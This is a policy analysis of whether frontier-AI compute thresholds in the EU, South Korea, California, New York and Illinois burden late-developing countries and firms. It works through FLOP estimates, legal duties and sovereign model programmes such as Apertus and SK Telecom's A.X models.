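# Do compute thresholds aimed at frontier AI constrain late-developing countries and firms?

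## The claim that latecomers are exempt, and what would make it true

Since 2023, several governments have written AI safety rules that apply only to models trained with more than a very large amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). A US executive order of October 2023 used 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American states have since adopted the same number in their own laws.

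Few organisations train at that scale. Most countries and companies work far below the frontier, meaning the most capable current models and their developers. Those that want to catch up are latecomers, and they have reason to ask whether rules for the largest models will hold them back too. Defenders of thresholds answer with the exemption argument, which is that the rules leave latecomers free because they train below the cut-off. Critics reply that governments will lower the cut-off as training becomes more efficient, and that controls on chips, cloud services and models already restrict countries and firms that have never trained a large model.

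### What a threshold counts

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using an enormous quantity of data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second, measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion FLOP per second and therefore 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

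Large training runs use thousands of chips, none of which works at full speed all the time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, therefore use this formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds of training

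Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps of the calculation to finish.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need roughly 32,000 Nvidia H100s, assuming 40% utilisation over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Each chip peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so it would contribute 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,200 chips. Across the ranges that Erben and colleagues give for utilisation and for the length of a modern run (two to four months), 10^26 FLOP could take 16,000 to 96,000 H100s. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, on 16,384 H100s.

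One can also estimate training compute without information about chips. Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one) in the training data: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. Multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens gives the estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that a regulator can see whether they agree.

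There is less agreement on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run, because the fine-tuning that follows usually adds about 1%. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters. By the time they wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about a fifth of the total compute for its R1 model after pre-training. The choice of definition can therefore decide whether a rule applies to a model whose pre-training compute is just under the threshold.

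### Why regulators count operations

A regulator who worries about what a model can do would rather measure that directly, but a full test of a model's dangerous capabilities needs a finished model. Training compute can be estimated earlier. Developers plan large runs carefully because the runs are expensive, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before pre-training starts that the model will cross a threshold.

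Outsiders can also check the compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that large computing clusters are physical and hard to hide, and that Taiwan's TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

Compute also tracks cost, which is the property that matters most for latecomers. Ten times the compute costs about ten times as much money. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, at what they call an optimistic price of $1.80 per H100-hour. The run in the example above would cost more, about $124 million for 69 million chip-hours at that price, because its 40% utilisation is lower than their figures imply. None of these figures includes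 salaries or the experiments before the main run.

Compute is still only a rough measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and would base most decisions about safety measures on the results.

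### The exemption argument in three premises

The exemption argument rests on the link between compute and cost. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 opinion piece in a newsletter on AI policy, argues that if the threshold slowly rises, only "a handful of the largest AI developers" will have to comply. It says the alternative is to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, which would cost enough to put many start-ups out of business. Heim and Koessler likewise expect a well-placed threshold to spare start-ups, small businesses and academic researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats exemption as an ordinary purpose of thresholds in all kinds of regulation.

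Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that if costs keep growing as they have, frontier training runs will soon cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. Belfield concludes that international governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world, because no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much.

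Most of these writers have start-ups and universities in mind. Late-developing countries are a harder case, and the argument needs three premises to cover them:

1. Latecomers train far below the threshold.
2. The threshold will stay out of their reach.
3. Nothing else in the regime binds below it.

Premises 1 and 3 together would make latecomers exempt today. Premise 2 is what would make the exemption last.

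A latecomer can be far behind the frontier and still exceed a fixed threshold, one that stays at an absolute figure until somebody amends it. Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030. A developer using a thousandth of that compute would train at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above both the European and the American thresholds. A frontier-relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run, would stay out of latecomers' reach as the frontier advanced. Belfield answers that governments intend the 10^26 figure to rise over time, so on his account too the exemption depends on future amendments.

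Premise 2 is also an odd comfort, because latecomers want to catch up. A latecomer that can never reach the threshold is exempt because it has failed to catch up.

Critics of premise 2 fear a downward ratchet, in which governments repeatedly lower the threshold and never raise it. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends largely on its purpose. A regulator who wants an early look at the largest models should raise it as the frontier grows, but one who wants to catch every model with some dangerous ability has to lower it as better algorithms reduce the compute that ability requires. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both, Erben and colleagues urged the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, and Transformer deliberately leaves the long-run question open.

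The worry about access challenges only premise 3. That premise is not quite true even under the EU's AI Act, whose documentation and copyright duties apply to general-purpose models both above and below 10^25 FLOP. The larger difficulty is that the features that make compute easy to check also make it easy to withhold. Chips are physical and few companies make them, so a government can stop a shipment in a way that it cannot stop an algorithm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a proposal that could be used both to check compute and to withhold it. Its reporting duty would apply "at the outset" only to large training runs, to spare smaller entities. But the same system could require developers to register before they get large-scale computing power, and could reserve that power for certified developers from participating countries. Developers in countries that stayed out would then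 lose access to it. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates from poorer countries raised similar concerns at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, warning that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies.

### When a rule constrains somebody

Both sides of this dispute use "constrain" loosely. A workable definition is that a rule constrains an actor only if it prevents something the actor would otherwise do, or makes it harder or more expensive. A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP does not constrain a government that could never have paid for a run a thousandth of that size, however unfair the ban may seem. Many governments may be in a similar position. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that public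 debts leave little room for costly AI industrial policy, and that helping businesses adopt AI is the better opportunity. Lack of money limits such a country long before any threshold does. The definition also includes effects that the exemption argument leaves out, since a rule can constrain a firm it does not directly cover.

Thresholds constrain developers most plainly by imposing duties on them directly. Heim and Koessler found that in July 2024 only one model on the EU market, Inflection-2 from the Californian start-up Inflection AI, had been officially reported to exceed 10^25 FLOP, though outside estimates also put models from OpenAI and Google above that threshold. The EU AI Act's duties for such models took effect in August 2025. A start-up in the same position now has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents, all at its own expense.

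Frontier regulation can also affect latecomers indirectly, through their suppliers. The paper in which Belfield defends the exemption also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would bar countries without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing advanced chips. A university in such a country that wanted to train a model at 10^22 FLOP would owe no duties under any threshold, but it could not import new advanced chips.

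A rule can also close off an option that nobody is using yet. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, lists a proposal by Scher and co-authors that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. A country whose largest run so far used 10^23 FLOP could sign without changing its current training, but it would give up the chance to scale up more than tenfold. By the formula above, 10^24 FLOP takes only about 320 H100s running for 90 days. Whether the rule constrains the country depends on whether it would otherwise have passed that limit, a forecast on which people can reasonably differ.

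Being excluded from writing the rules is a separate grievance. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Therese Kayikwamba Wagner of the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected at the UN in September 2026 that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. She could be right even if the standards placed no burden on her country. Not all latecomer governments oppose frontier rules, however. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 leaders, including those of Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, called that month for mandatory testing of advanced models and asked UN members to explore a new institution to oversee them.

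### Which latecomers

Which premise matters most depends on the latecomer. Countries with no large training programme use models that others have built. Premises 1 and 2 easily hold for them, so whether they are exempt depends almost entirely on premise 3, and in particular on whether they can rent computing power and get access to good models.

Middle powers with sovereign AI programmes, state-backed efforts to train or host models under national control, have more at stake. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats middle powers as a group with its own strategic problem and works through four scenarios for them. A government that pays for its own training runs has to consider how far they fall below a threshold, and it also needs a steady supply of foreign chips, so premises 1 and 3 can both be false for it.

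For firms that are scaling up, premise 2 is the weak one, because they plan to grow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw a sharp line. A firm whose model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP normally has none of the EU's systemic-risk duties, though the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. If the firm's next model uses a fifth more training compute, it takes on all of those duties at once.

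## What present threshold laws require, and of whom

Five laws impose safety duties based on the amount of compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws require documents, tests, incident reports and, in Illinois, an outside audit. None requires a developer to get a licence before training or bans training at any scale.

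The European law has two compute levels, so it has two rows below. In the American rows, a "large" developer is one that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Law | Compute level | Other conditions | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Foreign developers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP (a guideline) | Model generates text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Anyone who puts a model on the EU market | 2 August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
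| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP | Commission can also designate smaller models | All of the above, plus notification, evaluation, risk management, incident reports | Same | Same | Same |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Ministerial criteria on technology and risk | Risk management plan, user protection, report to the ministry | 30m won (about $20,300), after an ignored order | Activity abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market | 22 January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
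| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties for large developers | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: published safety framework | $1m per violation | Models available to Californians | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | As in California; academic research exempt | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1m, then $3m | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 |
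| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly audits of large developers | $1m, then $3m | Models developed, deployed or operating in Illinois | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

### Europe's two compute levels

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. By the formula in the previous section, that is about 32 H100s running for 90 days, or roughly $120,000 of chip rental at the price Heim and Koessler used. Start-ups and many universities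 can afford that.

The developer of such a model must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from part of this but still owe the copyright policy and the training-data summary. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* sets out the conditions for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer may not charge for it, even through a separate paid licence for commercial users. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts as charging, unless the data is used only for security.

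The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", the condition for systemic-risk duties. It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard moves with the frontier, but the compute threshold is fixed. A latecomer that crosses the threshold years after the leaders would therefore seem to have a decent case that its model poses no systemic risk. But the Act allows such arguments only exceptionally, and the developer has to convince the Commission.

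According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, the European total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). A developer that spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^24 on synthetic data has therefore crossed 10^25. The developer also cannot restart the count by calling an improved version a new model, because further training by the original developer belongs to the same model's lifecycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

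### South Korea's threshold and the official count of zero

Korea's draft decree, as described in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, covers a system only if it reaches 10^26 FLOP and also meets criteria that the science minister publishes, taking into account the state of the technology and the degree of risk. The minister could therefore narrow the rule without changing the compute threshold.

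According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a developer that meets both tests must have a risk management plan and user protection measures for the system's whole life cycle, and must report on them. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the ministry will order a company to correct a breach and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine of 30 million won is negligible compared with the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

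In September 2025, the government said that no model in Korea or abroad had reached this clause's standard, though it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily. In January 2026, as the Act was about to take effect, The Korea Herald reported that the government still knew of none. That appears to be the most recent official count.

The American law firm Crowell & Moring has since given a different number. Its *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts "only a handful" of models above 10^26 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Timing may explain part of the gap, and so may the ministerial criteria, since a model can exceed 10^26 and still fall outside the Korean clause. Officials may also have relied on developer-confirmed figures, which are rare. The disagreement hardly matters for latecomers, because they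 are far from making the list on either count.

In August 2026 the ministry's notice telling developers how to carry out the safety duty was still a draft. BSA, a software industry association, asked the ministry in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) to delay the notice until work on amending the Act was done. One of the amendments before parliament would let the state designate high-risk models for special oversight. According to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, its sponsors argue that the present Act has no adequate safety regime for such models.

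### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share a threshold and much of their wording. California's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Synthetic data is not on that list, so the same project can have a larger total under EU rules than under California's.

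Any developer above the 10^26-operation threshold must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. In Illinois, the basic report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and output types, the intended uses, and any restrictions, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Large developers must also publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. In California, catastrophic risk includes a model's contribution to an event that kills or seriously injures 50 or more people or does at least $1 billion of damage, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

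The revenue test spares a young company that manages to pay for a 10^26 run, but not every newcomer, because affiliates' revenue counts, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares its owner, according to the statute's text as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). An AI laboratory inside an Indian industrial conglomerate could therefore be "large" because of the group's revenue from steel and telephone subscriptions. It is less clear how the test would treat a laboratory owned by a foreign government.

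New York came close to having a law that covered models trained with much less compute. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the old definitions, under which compute costs above $5 million were enough for such a model to be covered. At the prices in the previous section, $5 million pays for about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the main threshold. Distilling a frontier model is an obvious way for a latecomer to catch up cheaply, so this clause could have covered the developers that defenders of thresholds say the rules don't affect.

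The final definition of a frontier model, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the March 2026 amendment also replaced a test based on compute spending with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A new state office can write further rules.

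Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California and New York do not require this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Duties to report, and the absence of licences

Under the European notification duty, a developer must tell the Commission that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, or will, but can carry on training. Other duties require developers to produce documentation and transparency reports and to test their own models. The Illinois audit checks a developer against duties that centre on its own safety framework. None of these is a licence, which would stop a developer from starting training or releasing a model until an authority agreed.

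Earlier California proposals included two stronger measures, third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but legislators left both out of SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

None of the five laws stops a developer below its threshold from training a model. The closest thing to a prohibition is the European Commission's power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU market. That power extends to models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so a latecomer could lose its European customers, though it would keep the model and could sell it elsewhere.

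The EU's lower level remains an exception to premise 3, that nothing else binds below the threshold. It requires some paperwork, probably a modest amount, from many developers far from the frontier.

### How a foreign developer comes under these laws

Foreign developers usually come under these laws by selling into the markets they cover. The EU AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Korea's Act applies to activity abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*. Crowell & Moring reads the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering any frontier developer whose models people in those states can access.

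A developer can also enter the European market without meaning to. If a European company builds a foreign model into a product and sells it in the EU, the foreign developer keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A Brazilian firm that never advertised in Europe could therefore have European obligations because its licence didn't exclude the EU. Joint projects need to settle who carries these duties. When several organisations develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For a regional language model, the coordinator may well be a university.

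Some laws also require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, whom the regulator can contact and, if necessary, pursue. The EU requires this of general-purpose providers outside the Union whatever their size, with an exception for open-source models below the systemic-risk level. Korea requires it only of bigger companies. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026), a company must meet any one of three thresholds, which are global revenue of 1 trillion won ($681 million), Korean sales of 10 billion won (about $6.8 million), or a million daily users in Korea. OpenAI and Google qualified in January 2026.

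The third route is to modify someone else's model, which is how many latecomers work. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below these thresholds.

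Someone who crosses the modification threshold with an ordinary model has to document only the additional compute and data. If the starting model is a systemic-risk model, they take on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company could therefore take on all these duties after using about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, a third of the headline threshold.

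### A 3 × 10^24 FLOP model from Bengaluru or São Paulo

Suppose an Indian or Brazilian firm trains a language model from scratch with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU and Korea. Under the earlier assumptions, training took about 960 H100s for 90 days, and renting the chips cost $3.7 million.

The model's training compute is thirty times the EU's lower threshold and about a third of the higher one. The firm has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data and appoint a representative in the EU. Because it charges for access, it cannot use the open-source exemption. It has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model. The maximum fine for ignoring its obligations would be several times the cost of the training run.

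In Korea the firm is at 3% of the threshold, so the frontier clause does not apply to it. Other parts of the Act apply regardless of compute. Generative services must label certain output as AI-generated. "High-impact" systems, which make or influence important decisions in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending, need risk management and human supervision however small the model. The test is how people use the AI, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), a newspaper column on the Act. A car-parts maker that uses AI to rank job applicants is covered. Lee adds that the government has postponed the sanctions but not the duties.

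If a Korean bank used the Indian firm's model to screen borrowers, it might be unclear who owed the high-impact duties. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that a lawyer at a Seoul conference in November 2026 complained that the Act leaves it unclear which duties fall on whom. The Indian firm would need a Korean representative once its sales in Korea reached 10 billion won. An Indian software group that sold the model itself might need one from the first day, because its worldwide revenue from ordinary IT services could already exceed a trillion won.

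The American state laws do not apply at all, since the model is more than thirty times below 10^26.

Now suppose the firm spends the same 3 × 10^24 FLOP on improving a model that somebody else trained. Its position in the EU then depends mostly on the size of that model:

| Starting model | Firm's compute as a share of the original | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch) | n/a | Provider, with all the general-purpose duties |
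| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 60% | Provider, for the modification only |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP (about the size of Llama 3.1 405B) | 7.5% | Not a provider of the model |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | 30% of the 10^25 stand-in | Not a provider, but just short of the full systemic-risk duties |

A firm has the fewest obligations if it builds on the largest model it can download and the most if it trains its own. The European rules therefore add a small burden for a government that wants a domestically trained model. The one-third figure is an indicative criterion, so a company close to it cannot be certain of its status.

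California's law is stricter about modification, at least on paper. Its compute total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, and it has no equivalent of the one-third rule. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model trained above 10^26 could arguably count as having trained a frontier model, however little compute it added. With revenue below $500 million, it would only have to file the basic report and report incidents. But it would be the only kind of latecomer that an American threshold covers today without a large training run of its own.

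## Sovereign AI programmes measured against the thresholds

Premise 1 of the exemption argument is that latecomers train far below the threshold. Checking it requires the training compute of their models, which developers seldom publish. They more often publish a model's parameter count and the number of text tokens it was trained on, which are enough to make a usable estimate.

### The 6ND estimate

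The rule of thumb, known as 6ND, is the one introduced earlier:

pre-training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a passage again each time the developer reuses it. Learning takes four of the six operations because the computer has to work out both how each parameter should change and what error signal to pass to the previous layer.

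Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters among many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N must count only the active parameters, those that process a given token. SK Telecom's A.X K1, a Korean model, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly using the total, which news stories usually report, gives 3.1 × 10^25, nearly sixteen times too much and well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

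PPC Land quotes an example from the European Commission's guidelines in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives the same figure.

### Apertus, worked in full

Apertus is a family of open models that a publicly funded consortium of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers trained it from scratch, meaning that they started from random parameters and not from someone else's model. According to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, the larger version has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens in more than 1,800 languages. So:

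6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team's figure is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, from a script that counts the operations in each layer, so the 6ND rule of thumb is about 7% too low. The rule mainly leaves out work done in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the other tokens in the same passage. Much of that work involves no parameters, so 6ND doesn't count it. The missing work comes to about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP under the script's formulas for the 4,096-token passages that the team used, slightly more than the whole gap. It grows per token with the length of the passage, so the rule underestimates by more for models trained on long documents with ordinary attention.

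The discrepancy is larger for A.X K1. Before training, SK Telecom planned to use 2.548 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 30% more than 6ND gives, though this was not a measurement. It seems reasonable to treat 6ND as a low estimate, with actual compute possibly up to about 30% higher.

The other method, multiplying chip-hours by an assumed speed, can produce much larger errors. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that the Commission's guidance allows developers to estimate compute either way. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on H100 chips amount to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies an average of about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly half the H100's peak speed.

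Apertus's main run took around 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia GH200s, which have about the same peak speed as the chips in the Commission's example. At the speed used in that example, the run would total 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the systemic-risk threshold. But the chips averaged about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which puts the total at about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Hernández-Cano and colleagues can tell this because they know how many operations they performed, but a regulator with only the rental records could easily put the model on the wrong side.

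The EU's total also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If work after pre-training made up a fifth of the total, as it did for DeepSeek's R1, Apertus would be at 8.4 × 10^24, which is below 10^25 but not far below. Heim and Koessler expected a well-placed threshold to spare academic researchers. The EU's threshold spares the Apertus researchers, but a successor model with 50% more compute would cross it. The 10^26 threshold in Korea and the American states is fifteen times the compute of the pre-training run.

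### South Korea's competition

South Korea has the best-documented sovereign programme. In 2025 its science ministry started a competition in which teams train their own models on state-funded chips and judges eliminate teams at each stage. In August 2026 the ministry cut the field from four teams to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It dropped another start-up, Motif Technologies, despite strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*).

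According to its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom calculated its compute budget by multiplying 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips by 75 days and by an expected 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. It then chose the size of the model to fit that budget. During training, it increased the number of chips to 1,536.

The successor, A.X K2, took less compute. SK Telecom planned to train it on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The model has 688 billion parameters but still only 33 billion active ones, and it was pre-trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It beat its predecessor by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. SK Telecom had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate data but used roughly half, because it lacked the chips and time to train on the rest, not because of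 any compute threshold. Training on everything would have taken about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Upstage's compute total depends on whether its two models count as one. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 102 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. With 12 billion active parameters, that is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Upstage then built the larger Solar Open 2 from this model, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Training it with 15 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens adds another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. EU guidance treats further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the two runs may count together, for a total of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

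Synthetic data could add to the European total. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens with AI. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter in the generating model, because there is no learning step. If that model had 50 billion active parameters, generating the 4.5 trillion tokens would have taken 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a third as much as the training run.

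Chip-hours again give a higher estimate than tokens. According to Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*, the model's public information page, training took 2 million B200-hours. If Upstage's chips averaged the same speed as SK Telecom's B200s, about 5.2 × 10^14 operations per second, that would be 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, three and a half times the token-based estimate. Some of those hours probably went to other work. 양, in *래블업, 국책 AI 모델 사업 3차수 진출*, reports that Upstage's consortium partners also used the project's cluster of about 1,000 H100s and B200s to compress and test models. By either estimate, Solar Open 2 took less than half of 10^25 FLOP.

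LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is the largest of the Korean models, with 750 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active (서, 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*). The other recent models in this section were trained on 8 to 20 trillion tokens. If LG used a similar number, training K-EXAONE 2.0 took between 1.8 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have needed 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Motif's model, with 13 billion active parameters, would have needed nearly 13 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP.

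### India, the Gulf and other programmes

India's models are smaller. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, surveys them. Two of the main ones, Sarvam 30B from the start-up Sarvam and Param2 from the BharatGen consortium, are mixture-of-experts models with only 2.4 billion active parameters each. Either would have needed about 69 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times what SK Telecom used for A.X K2. Sarvam also trained a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch. If about a tenth of its parameters are active and it was trained on 8 to 20 trillion tokens, training took between 5 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

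Models for a single Indian language are far smaller still. *Agaram 2.5B* reports that a search of model listings in October 2026 found no larger public model trained from scratch mainly for Tamil. A model with 2.5 billion parameters would need 6.7 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's lower level of 10^23 FLOP. Tamil-800M, from July 2026, used 4 billion tokens, which is about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6ND estimate.

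Other developers adapt foreign models. Tamil-LLaMA adds 16,000 Tamil tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and continues its training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) extends the vocabulary of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano for Indian languages and continues its pre-training. Its title evidently uses "sovereign" for a model that was not trained from scratch. For these projects, the relevant figure is the compute the new developer added.

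For the Gulf, Japan, Singapore and Latin America, the estimates below use parameter and token counts that developers released, which are not always available for a country's newest models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023. All its parameters are active, so training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than for any Korean model whose token count is known. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 7B used about 5.2 trillion tokens, and PLaMo-100B, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, used 2 trillion. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then began adapting models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre, continues the training of Llama 3.1. Even training a 70-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens would take only 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

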